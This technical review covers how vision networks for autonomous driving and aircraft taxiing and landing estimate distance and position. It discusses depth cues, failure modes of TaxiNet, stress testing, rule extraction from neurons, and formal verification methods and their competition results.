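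When a network takes several inputs, the others need to be held constant while the image is altered. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a network that plans a car's path from a camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They used an image-editing model to change details such as the state of a traffic light, kept the other two inputs fixed, and recorded how the network's internal features responded. In a separate test with 9,000 images, the image by itself accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in those features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for a further 18.5%. A simultaneous change in speed could easily have hidden the effect of the traffic light.

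The best-known controlled edits of this kind are in van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* They wanted to know how a network estimates the distance of a car from one image, and geometry offers two ways:

From apparent size: Z = f · H / h

From vertical position: Z = f · Y / (y − y_h)

Here Z is the distance and f the focal length of the camera in pixels (in these two formulas only). H is the car's real height and h its height in the image. Y is the height of the camera above the road, y the vertical position in the image where the car meets the road, and y_h the vertical position of the horizon, with y counted downwards. If the focal length is 700 pixels and the car and camera heights are both 1.5 metres, a car 15 metres away is 70 pixels tall and meets the road 70 pixels below the horizon. At 30 metres, both measurements are 35 pixels. The two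 cues agree in ordinary photographs, so we can't tell which one a network uses from its accuracy on them.

Van Dijk and de Croon separated the cues by cutting cars out of driving images and pasting them into free spaces in others. In one series they changed the car's position and size together, as happens in reality, up to three times the original distance. In another they moved the car up the image but kept its size, and in a third they shrank it but left its wheels where they were. All four networks they tested still roughly tracked the distance when only the position changed, but their estimates did not change when only the size did. In the example above, the estimate would stay at 15 metres for a car shrunk to 35 pixels with its wheels still 70 pixels below the horizon.

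A network that relies on vertical position must account for where the camera points. If the camera tilts so that everything moves 10 pixels down the image, and the network does not correct for the tilt, the 70 pixels become 80 and the estimate falls from 15 metres to 13.1. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated such tilts by cropping the images at different heights. All four networks only partly corrected for the tilt. For MonoDepth, the network they studied most closely, the horizon in the estimated depth map moved about 7 pixels for every 10 it should have.

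MonoDepth also had trouble with unfamiliar objects. When a fridge and a dog were pasted onto the road, its depth map showed flat road in their place. In the preprint, van Dijk and de Croon added a dark shadow under each object, and the network then detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. A car reduced to its bottom and side edges still produced an almost complete car in the depth map. These tests used only a handful of images, but they show that MonoDepth can miss an obstacle with no dark edge where it touches the ground.

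### What newer depth networks rely on

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, a later web article, repeats several of these tests on DPT, a network with a newer design. The article reports that the point where an object meets the ground still matters to DPT, but less than it did to MonoDepth, and that size now contributes too. DPT also handled camera tilt better and detected the fridge without a shadow. Its training images were more varied, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the design. In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) tested several depth methods with relative size as the cue and found a mean accuracy of about 77%, so newer networks do not all ignore size.

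Other researchers have looked for depth cues inside networks. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to solve tasks such as finding the horizon, using only the internal features of each of 20 large vision models. The features of Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth network, gave the best results overall. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) finds depth-related features for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture inside DINO, a vision model trained without depth labels.

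However, a network can contain information that its output does not reflect. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models that take both images and text which of two objects was closer. In some rendered scenes, the object lower in the image was the farther one. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in only 42.8% of these scenes, although a linear readout of its internal features gave the right order in 99.0%. Vertical position misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. These models choose between objects and don't estimate metres, but the result is a good reason to prefer editing images over inspecting features to learn what the output depends on.

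Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, edited three-dimensional scenes and rendered them again, so they knew the exact true depth after every edit. They tested nine recent depth networks on 13,693 variations of 38 scenes. The table shows how much the error varied between versions of the same scene for some of the edits, averaged over the nine networks.

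| Edit | Variation in error |
|---|---|
| Focal length changed, with the camera moved to keep the object about the same size in the image | 0.55 |
| Camera rolled sideways | 0.42 |
| All materials in the scene swapped | 0.37 |
| Thin bars placed in front of the object | 0.35 |
| Object moved | 0.26 |
| Lighting changed | 0.18 |
| Object enlarged, with the camera moved so that it fills the same pixels | 0.18 |

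The networks handled changes to the camera less well than movement of the object, which fits the 2019 results on tilt. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) finds that current depth networks, including Depth Anything V2, are still sensitive to roll.

The low value for enlarged objects doesn't show that the networks estimate distance correctly, because Nugent and colleagues rescaled each network's estimates to best fit the object's true depth before measuring the error. A network that put every part of a chair at twice its real distance would therefore have no error. The test measures whether the estimated shape is right, but a vehicle that has to stop before an obstacle needs to know how far away it is.

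### Separating the network's cues from the generator's artefacts

The main weakness of generated edits is that they show what the network and the generator do together. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods use one black box to explain another. The earring in the face experiment is a case in point. The age network may associate earrings with age, as Ha and Bender suspect. But the generator may also have learned that adults often wear earrings, and add one whenever the code moves towards "adult". They ran a separate edit for glasses but not for earrings, so their results don't settle which explanation is right. (Proofs that use a generator in place of the camera face a related difficulty.)

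Passing the image through the generator without changing the image's code shows how much the generator itself affects the estimate. If the estimate moves from 3.2 metres to 2.9, the generator alone caused the 0.3-metre change. A reconstruction can also look convincing but lose the feature that matters. Atad and colleagues found that an older type of generator reproduced the general appearance of a fractured vertebra but mostly lost the fracture. A generator that lost a faded centreline in the same way would be of little use for testing whether a taxiing network relies on the centreline.

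Another method does without a generator. Kelly and colleagues start from a scan that a classifier labels healthy and find the most similar scan that it labels diseased. They identify the pixels in the diseased scan that are sufficient for its label, then shift a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the label changes. If no shift works, they enlarge the patch. A version for regression could continue until the estimate reached the target. The edited scans may not look medically plausible, but Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't require plausibility, because an auditor wants to find meaningless changes that flip the diagnosis. That argument is fair for finding faults but weaker for learning what the network relies on in normal operation, since the edited images may be unlike any that the camera would record.

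Cutting and pasting leaves artefacts too, such as a hard edge around the car. If these alone had caused the networks' errors, the estimates would also have been wrong when van Dijk and de Croon changed the car's position and size together. In that series, however, three of the four networks gave estimates close to the true distance, while the fourth overestimated it.

Rendering the scene again avoids both problems, and it suits taxiing because most of the images already come from a flight simulator. An engineer could remove the skid marks from a simulated runway, keep the aircraft in the same position and attribute any change in the estimate to the skid marks. The result would still apply only to simulated images, because the network might respond differently to skid marks on real concrete.

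## Large errors: what they look like and how they are found

An engineer who edits an image to learn what moves the estimate has to choose the image first. For safety, the images that matter most are those with dangerously large errors, and the average error says little about whether any exist. Suppose engineers test two taxiing networks on the same 1,000 images:

| Error | Network A | Network B |
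|---|---|---|
| On 990 of the images | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| On the other 10 | 0.5 m | 10.4 m |
| Mean | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Median | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Root mean square | 0.5 m | 1.1 m |
| Worst | 0.5 m | 10.4 m |

The mean errors are equal and B has the lower median error, but B's worst errors could put an aircraft off the runway. The root mean square gives large errors more weight, so a value far above the median suggests that some errors are very large. *IMU-Free Body-Frame State Estimation with Sparse Scene Flow for Quadcopters* (2026) reports this pattern for a small drone that spent most of its flight hovering. The large errors occurred around take-off and landing, the riskiest moments.

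Large errors often concentrate in situations that are rare in the data. In an example from *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (Puetz, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), a network that estimates heart rate gets worse at rare but critical heart rates, and the overall mean error barely reflects this. How dangerous an error is also depends on the situation in which it occurs. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that the same error is far more dangerous when a fast drone is near a wall than when it is in an empty hallway.

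### Estimates pulled toward the middle

Most regression networks learn by minimising the squared error. If, judging from the image, an aircraft is equally likely to be 2 or 6 metres from the centreline, the output that minimises the expected squared error is 4 metres. When most training images come from near the centreline, this averaging pulls uncertain estimates toward it.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) measures the effect on a small network that learns the function y = 2x from noisy values of x. On average, the network's outputs shrink toward the middle by the factor

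λ = 1 / (1 + 1/s²)

where s is the spread of the true inputs divided by the spread of the noise. At s = 3 the factor is 0.9, and at s = 1 it is 0.5. If the same formula held for taxiing, with s = 1 and the training positions centred on zero, an aircraft 6 metres out would get an average estimate of 3 metres. The controller would then make only half the correction for distance, just when the aircraft needed it most. The network shrank its outputs as much as a simple straight-line fit did, and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) did not change the factor.

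Steering networks for cars have the same problem. In the data for *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), more than 90% of the steering-wheel angles were within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and a network trained on all the data was biased toward going straight. The researchers therefore tried discarding about 50% or 85% of the near-straight examples. *Experiments in Autonomous Driving Through Imitation Learning* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a network gave the same command, almost straight and slightly to the right, for every image.

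Chakraborty and Bansal trace TaxiNet's unusually large errors near the runway's edges to the camera's view. When the aircraft is near an edge and points away from the centreline, little of the runway is visible. The camera is on the right wing, so the problem is worse when the aircraft is to the right of the centreline.

### Similar markings, shadows and light

At one place on a simulated runway, Chakraborty and Bansal found that TaxiNet steered the aircraft toward a painted strip at the side as if it were the centreline, and eventually off the runway. After they covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch and repeated the run, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, when the strip was too dark to see. When they pasted the brighter daytime strip into the night image, the error in the estimated distance grew with the strip's brightness.

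Darkness can also cause failures. Further along the same runway, an aircraft that started near the left edge taxied correctly in the morning but left the runway at night, because the centreline was poorly lit. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that on some other runways, centreline lights prevented failures at night that occurred by day. Night-time test results from one airport therefore don't carry over to another.

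Fremont and colleagues varied six conditions in their simulated runs of Boeing's TaxiNet: the aircraft's starting position (two coordinates) and heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

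The aircraft consistently failed in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright. Shortly after noon, the aircraft's own shadow enters the image and moves across it during the afternoon. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The aircraft also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Tyre marks had a negligible effect.

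Retraining on new images from the whole range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%, or 83% when the researchers spread the conditions more evenly. It also removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but not the failures at the crossing. A third network, trained with extra images from around the crossing, succeeded in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. But it still typically deviated by several metres at the crossing and did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway.

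### From simulated to real images

These results all come from a simulator. *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (2026) cites a 2021 satellite pose estimation competition, run by the European Space Agency and Stanford University, as evidence that networks trained on synthetic images have difficulty with realistic ones.

The gap can also be small. *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images* (2025) trained a network on synthetic images of an Airbus A320 with randomised textures to estimate an inspection camera's position and orientation relative to the aircraft. On real images, the median and root-mean-square errors were below 0.24 metres and 2 degrees. A similar network trained further on 36 real images had larger errors, about 0.50 metres and 7 degrees, but it was tested on only nine images. This task is easier than finding a worn line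 on wet concrete because the aircraft is parked and its shape is known.

Engineers need real images with known positions to measure the gap for landing, but *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports a notable lack of open datasets that contain them. Researchers mostly use images from X-Plane or Google Earth instead.

### Errors that last for many frames

A vehicle's controller can tolerate errors that differ randomly from one frame to the next. If each estimate has an independent error of about 1 metre, the average of 25 estimates has an error of about 0.2 metres. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that stays the same. *Observation Quality in DSM-Assisted Aerial Localization* (2026) proposes a measure that separates the two cases. It averages the errors e within each window of m successive frames, squares the result and takes the mean over all windows:

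mean over windows of | (1/m) Σ eᵢ |²

Over a window of four frames, errors of +1, −1, +1 and −1 metres average 0, while four errors of +1 metre average 1 metre. The mean absolute error is 1 metre in both cases.

Kadron and colleagues found runs of large errors in TaxiNet. In one sequence of 34 successive images, every distance estimate was off by more than 1 metre, and in another of 65, every heading estimate was off by more than 5 degrees. They did not record whether the errors within a sequence had the same sign, but the errors probably did, because successive images look alike.

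A delay can also produce a lasting error. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), a drone's camera-based estimate of its closing speed lagged by about 0.49 seconds. Shifting the estimates earlier in time removed 91% of the variance in the error, so little of it was noise. When it was time to cut the thrust, the estimate averaged 0.53 metres per second, above the safe landing limit of 0.5, while the true speed was 0.27. In ten landings, the safety system sent the drone back to a hover, and it landed on the second attempt. The error was harmless because the drone was slowing down. If it had been speeding up, the same delay would have made the estimate too low.

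### Estimates for unfamiliar scenes

A network produces an estimate even when the scene is unlike its training images. Chakraborty and Bansal tested a wheeled robot whose network estimates the next point to drive to from a camera image. In one hallway, the network placed the point inside a wall, and the robot crashed. When they recoloured the wall to match another in the building, the network placed the point on open floor. The network also ignored a glass door through which the floor was visible. Nothing in the outputs distinguished these bad points from good ones. Landing networks can fail in the same way, and a later section describes one that placed the runway end 184 metres too near.

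### Searching for the worst sequence of images

Random testing can easily miss failures like these. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find the side-strip failure once. At that rate, 100 random runs have about an even chance of missing it. Researchers therefore use search algorithms that concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause failures.

Julian and colleagues applied one such method, adaptive stress testing, to their small taxiing network. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations. After 20 seconds the aircraft was 0.287 metres from the centreline on average and never more than 1.015 metres away, so the network appeared to work well. They then searched for sequences of small image disturbances that would push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline.

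The camera takes one image per second, and a disturbance can change each of its 128 pixels by up to ε. Searching over 128 numbers at every step would be hopeless. Instead, Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, to find the disturbance of size ε that changes the steering command most in each direction. The search then only has to choose a size and a direction, left or right, at each step. Its objective is to find the most likely sequence that ends in failure:

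maximise Σ log p(εₜ), provided that the aircraft leaves the taxiway

Here p is a bell curve centred on zero, so smaller disturbances count as more likely. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with the aircraft's final distance from failure. The table shows the results when every disturbance had the maximum size, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1.

| Size of disturbance ε | Failure found | Steps to failure |
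|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – |
| 0.027 | No | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 |
| 0.029 | Yes | 24 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 |

At 0.040, pushing the aircraft left at every step was enough to take it off the taxiway. At 0.035 it was not, but the search found that steering right first and then sharply left was. The disturbances darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between dashes. Julian and colleagues replayed the same strategy from other starting points. Only the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge, so the gaps are a real weakness of this network.

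Which failure counts as most likely depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. Because the scores add up over the steps, the 11-step failure at 0.040 counts as more likely than the 26-step failure at 0.028. The method also treats successive disturbances as independent, but a puddle or a skid mark stays in view for several frames.

The lack of failures at 0.027 doesn't prove that disturbances of that size are harmless. The search started from one position near the centreline, used only the strongest push to the left or right, and covered only a sample of the possible sequences. Whether failures are found also depends on the search method. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random disturbances at each step, the aircraft never went beyond 5 metres at ε = 0.035, although disturbances of that size can cause failures.

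### Searching for a failed landing

Falsification is a more general name for searching for a case that violates a written requirement. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, used a falsification tool called Breach on a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58 during the last 800 metres of its approach. A neural network finds the rough area of the runway in the image. Conventional software then locates known points on the runway and calculates the aircraft's pose, so the errors don't come from the network alone. The approach has to satisfy five requirements until the aircraft is 5 metres above the ground:

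| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | From 2.6 m/s below to 5.1 m/s above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | Up to 1.51 m/s either way |
| Descent rate | From zero to twice the rate of a 3° descent |
| Sideways position | Within 2° of the runway's centreline, measured from its far end |
| Height | Within 0.7° of the 3° path, with a margin around the touchdown point |

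Shoouri and colleagues first gave the controller the true position and used Breach to add noise to one quantity at a time, raising the noise limit until a requirement failed. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 metres in sideways position, 15% in distance and 16% in height. With the camera in use, the average errors were only 0.28 metres sideways and 0.69 metres in height, and landings that began on the correct path met all five requirements.

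They then varied the starting point over a grid of 21 × 21 positions, up to 10 metres off the path sideways and vertically. With true positions, the landing met the requirements for starting points from −6 to +7 metres sideways and −9 to +8 metres vertically. With positions estimated from camera images, those ranges shrank to −4 to +6 metres sideways and −7 to +6 metres vertically. Most failures violated the limits on sideways speed or descent rate. In some, the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the camera's view and the position estimates became useless.

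Breach tried only five noise samples for each noise limit, so the true tolerances may be smaller than these limits. If one in ten noise sequences within a limit caused a failure, five random samples would include none of them 59% of the time. The tests also left out wind and errors in several quantities at once.

A search can only find failures that its variables can produce. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), for example, varies only the camera's roll and the image contrast when testing a network that locates runway corners. Even an exhaustive search over these two variables could not reveal a problem with shadows or side markings.

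### Extracting rules from the network's neurons

Prophecy, a tool developed at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, looks for signs of correct and incorrect behaviour inside the network. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe how it works. The user supplies a trained network, a property of its output and a set of images. For each image, Prophecy records which neurons in a chosen layer are on (above zero) or off, and whether the property holds. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the neurons, to predict whether the property holds. Each path through the tree that leads only to images with the same answer becomes a rule:

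pattern of neurons on and off ⇒ property of the output

A rule's support is the number of images that fit it. A rule with high support is more likely to hold for new images, but only a verifier can prove that it always does.

Kadron and colleagues applied Prophecy to Boeing's TaxiNet with 13,885 simulated images. They set correctness limits of 1 metre and 5 degrees, and looked for patterns under each limit separately and under both together. They found 396 patterns for correct behaviour and 418 for incorrect, each covering at least 10 images. One pattern for correct distances requires only that five neurons be off, and covers 1,792 images, or 13% of the set.

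Boeing's code prevents the estimates themselves from violating the safety limits of 10 metres and 90 degrees, so there were no violations from which to learn patterns. Kadron and colleagues therefore used the small network of Julian and colleagues with 51,462 reduced images, and added stricter limits of 8 and 5 metres. The table gives the number of images that the main patterns covered. A sequence is a run of successive images that all fit the pattern.

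| Network | What the pattern indicates | Images covered | Sequences | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's | Distance error at most 1 m | 1,792 | 62 | 236 images |
| Boeing's | Distance error above 1 m | 403 | 24 | 34 images |
| Boeing's | Heading error above 5° | 558 | 30 | 65 images |
| Small | Distance estimate within 5 m of zero | 750 | 108 | 18 images |
| Small | Distance estimate beyond 5 m | 259 | 76 | 11 images |

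### What the patterns pointed to in the image

To find out what a pattern responds to, Kadron and colleagues used GradCAM++, a heatmap method that highlights the areas of an image with the most influence on chosen neurons. It highlighted most of the image when they applied it directly to the distance estimate, but when they applied it to the five neurons in the pattern for correct distances, it highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, as the experts expected. The pattern helps because it turns a continuous estimate into the yes-or-no question of whether the error is below 1 metre, and GradCAM++ was built for that kind of question.

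A heatmap for one image can highlight details that matter only in that image. Averaging heatmaps over many images doesn't solve this, because the centreline moves in the picture as the aircraft taxis. An average over 236 images left only a very small highlighted area. Kadron and colleagues therefore averaged over shorter sequences, in which the scene changes little. In two sequences that fit the pattern for correct distances, the highlighted pixels differed, but in both they covered the gap between the nose and the centreline.

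One sequence with incorrect distances highlighted a blue line on the ground, which probably interfered with the estimate. Another highlighted nothing, perhaps because the image contained no feature that the network could use to determine the distance. These explanations are hypotheses. Kadron and colleagues did not remove the blue line and run the network again, as Chakraborty and Bansal did with the side strip.

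### What Prophecy could guarantee

Marabou could not handle Boeing's network, so Kadron and colleagues could only test the network's patterns statistically, on 2,777 further images. The patterns for correct behaviour were very precise, meaning that the network nearly always behaved correctly when one appeared. When a pattern for incorrect behaviour appeared, the network behaved incorrectly more than 70% of the time.

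They obtained proofs for the small network. They took a sequence of images that fit a pattern and recorded the lowest and highest brightness of each pixel across the sequence. These ranges define a box that contains every image in the sequence and infinitely many others. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the distance estimate is within the limit for every image in the box that fits the pattern.

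For the 10-metre limit, this succeeded for 33 of the 111 sequences with at least five images, and the longest stretch with a proof had 17 images. For the 8-metre and 5-metre limits, the longest had nine. Some proofs worked without the pattern as a condition, but the patterns still helped to choose the images. Kadron and colleagues obtained no proofs when they tried random sequences that met the limit.

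These proofs bound the estimate but not its error, because nobody knows the true position for every image in a box. Gopinath and colleagues had the same problem with a network that estimates the noise of an aircraft wing section, so they instead set out to prove that its outputs stay within the range seen in the training data, plus a margin equal to the average error.

Failed proofs can also be useful. In a separate set of 7,385 images, Marabou found counterexamples to the 10-metre limit for 19 of 58 sequences. Each counterexample is an image that resembles its neighbours in the sequence and fits the pattern for safe estimates, but makes the network output more than 10 metres. Kadron and colleagues converted the counterexamples back into full-size runway pictures, and 17 still fitted the pattern. They argue that these images are more plausible than arbitrary counterexamples because they fit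 into a real sequence. But the box lets each pixel vary independently, so some may be images that no camera on the aircraft could take.

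## Proving limits on the estimate for small image changes

For their proofs about the small taxiing network, Kadron and colleagues needed a verifier that could check infinitely many images at once. Verifiers do this by calculating with whole sets of values. They start from a perturbation set of images and work towards the reachable set, which contains every output the network can give for those images. For a single estimated quantity, the reachable set is a range, which must lie within the tolerance. Finding the exact range usually takes too much computation, so most verifiers first compute an over-approximation and then tighten it if it is too wide to settle the question.

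### Carrying bounds through the layers

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method. It starts with the lowest and highest brightness of each pixel and calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron, one layer at a time. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the calculation:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Let x be the brightness of a single pixel and f(x) an estimate in metres, with f(0.5) = 0.5. If ε = 0.5, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and if δ = 0.6, the estimate must stay between −0.1 and 1.1 metres.

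The first ReLU ranges from 0 to 1. The input of the second ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its output ranges from 0 to 0.5. If the two outputs could vary independently, their difference would range from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range extends below −0.1, so the verifier returns no answer. But the estimate can never be −0.5, because the first ReLU is 0 only when x = 0 and the second is 0.5 only when x = 1. The intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x. In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same pixels, and the ranges grow wider with every layer.

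Linear bounds keep the connection by limiting each neuron with expressions that still contain x. Because x is never negative here, the first ReLU simply equals x. The second can be on or off. Over the range in question, its output is never above the straight line x/2, and never below 0 or below x − 0.5. This gives

f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

f(x) ≤ x − 0 ≤ 1, or f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

Both upper limits are valid, and either one completes the proof. The second is tighter, so the choice of lines matters. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verifier competition described by Ladner and colleagues, adjusts the slopes of its lines step by step to make the final bounds as tight as it can.

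A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared terms. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, write it as

Z = C + Σₖ αₖGₖ, with each αₖ between −1 and 1

In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5α₁. The second ReLU becomes 0.125 + 0.25α₁ + 0.125α₂, where α₂ is a new term for the uncertainty about whether that ReLU is on. Subtracting this from x gives 0.375 + 0.25α₁ − 0.125α₂, which ranges from 0 to 0.75. The shared α₁ partly cancels, which could not happen with intervals. Star sets add linear constraints on the α terms. They can be tighter than zonotopes, but finding a bound then requires solving a small optimisation problem.

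| Method | Range for f(x) | Within −0.1 to 1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1.0 | No |
| Linear bounds, looser choice of line | 0 to 1.0 | Yes |
| Zonotope | 0 to 0.75 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, tighter choice of line | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Star set | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |

### Splitting into cases

In larger networks, even the tighter methods often leave a range that is too wide. The verifier can then split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the example, the natural place to split is x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. Below that point, the second ReLU is 0, so f(x) = x, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. Above it, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, the cases give the true range, 0 to 0.5.

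Keeping the linear expressions matters here too. If the verifier used plain intervals above the split, it would subtract a range of 0 to 0.5 from a range of 0.5 to 1 and get 0 to 1. That result would still be enough for this δ but not for δ = 0.4.

Verifiers can split a problem into cases by dividing the range of an input or by fixing a neuron as "on" or "off". Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few, because halving the ranges of four inputs gives just 16 boxes. Halving the ranges of 128 pixels would give 2¹²⁸ boxes, so for images verifiers usually split neurons. Only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative need splitting. With n such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but a verifier can drop a whole group of cases once its bounds prove the property for all of them. This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks.

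### Writing the network as an optimisation problem

A verifier can also describe the network exactly as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has input z, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output r must satisfy

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

where a is either 0 or 1. If a = 0, the first and third constraints force r to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal z. For the second ReLU in the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5. A solver that minimises and then maximises x − r under these constraints finds 0 and 0.5.

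Each uncertain ReLU adds one such switch, so the worst case again doubles with every neuron. Solvers avoid most of the work by first letting each switch a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear, and then fixing the switches one by one. This is faster when l and u are tight, so α,β-CROWN calculates tight bounds first and uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks. Luo and Liu use similar switches in their proofs about keypoint networks.

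Engineers can shrink the program by encoding only the last layers of a network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) for an Audi network that estimates a car's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". Nobody can define a road that bends right with a formula over pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise one from the values of neurons near the output. They replaced the earlier layers with the ranges of values these neurons took on the training images. These ranges were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

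The statement about steering far left was proved, but the statement that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right could not be. The successful proof applies only if the neurons stay within their recorded ranges during operation, which a monitor has to check, and the small classifier recognises the bend correctly.

### Two limits on one output

To prove that a classifier keeps the label "stop sign", a verifier has to show that the stop-sign score stays above every other score. With ten labels, that means nine comparisons:

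Classifier: minimum of (y_stop − yⱼ) > 0 for every other label j

The size of the scores is irrelevant. If an alteration raises all ten scores by 5, the label stays the same. A regression model has no second output to compare with, and a rise of 5 metres is exactly what the proof has to exclude. The verifier needs a lower and an upper limit on the same output:

Regression: minimum of f ≥ f(x) − δ, and maximum of f ≤ f(x) + δ

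The lower and upper limits are calculated separately. In the example with two ReLUs, the lower limit came from the line above the second ReLU, and the upper limit came from a line below it. A line that improves one limit has no effect on the other. TaxiNet has two outputs, so each image requires four limits.

In return, an engineer learns more from the range than from a yes or no. If the estimate for the original image is 3.0 metres and the verifier computes a range of 2.5 to 3.6, it has proved the property for every δ of 0.6 metres or more. Branch-and-bound tools usually stop once they have proved or disproved the property for one δ, so finding the smallest provable tolerance takes several runs. If the engineer halves the interval of candidate tolerances with each run, eight runs narrow it from 2 metres to less than 1 centimetre.

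### What current verifiers can prove

The yearly competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what the tools can do. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. In the previous round, participants also had to choose their settings before they saw the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

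Three problem sets in the 2026 round involve networks that estimate a continuous quantity from images or sensor readings. The table shows α,β-CROWN's best results. Parameters are a network's weights and constants.

| Problem set | What varies | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (LinearizeNN) | Position, heading and two numbers that change the image's appearance | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
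| Distance to a vehicle ahead (cGAN) | Distance and four numbers that change the image's appearance | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part (Collins RUL) | Sensor readings over time | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |

The taxiing problems use the network of Katz and colleagues, joined to an image generator that replaces the camera. The output must stay within a band around a straight-line approximation. Nine tools settled all 60 problems, and PyRAT, one of the nine, took at most 1.6 seconds per problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, settled only 15.

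In the distance problems, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the one requested. More than half of these properties were false. The sensor problems have no images, but they come closest to an aviation requirement. Some of them change 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40% and limit how much the estimated life can change as a result.

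In the two image sets, only four or five numbers vary, which makes splitting the inputs practical. Ladner and colleagues describe no set that combines noise on every pixel with a tolerance in metres. The closest set uses a small version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects, with colour images of 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties, but these only require that at least one box still detects the same object and don't limit how far the box moves.

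Results for classifiers give a rough idea of how pixel noise affects the difficulty of verification. On colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers, within 100 seconds per property. These networks have at most 76,000 parameters, but the tool's developers, who proposed these problems, had removed the easy ones. On VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, the same tool proved all 18 properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of neurons that could be either on or off matters more, and it grows with ε.

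Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it reduces accuracy. One of the competition's networks, trained for ε = 2/255, labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A taxiing network trained this way would probably also have larger average errors.

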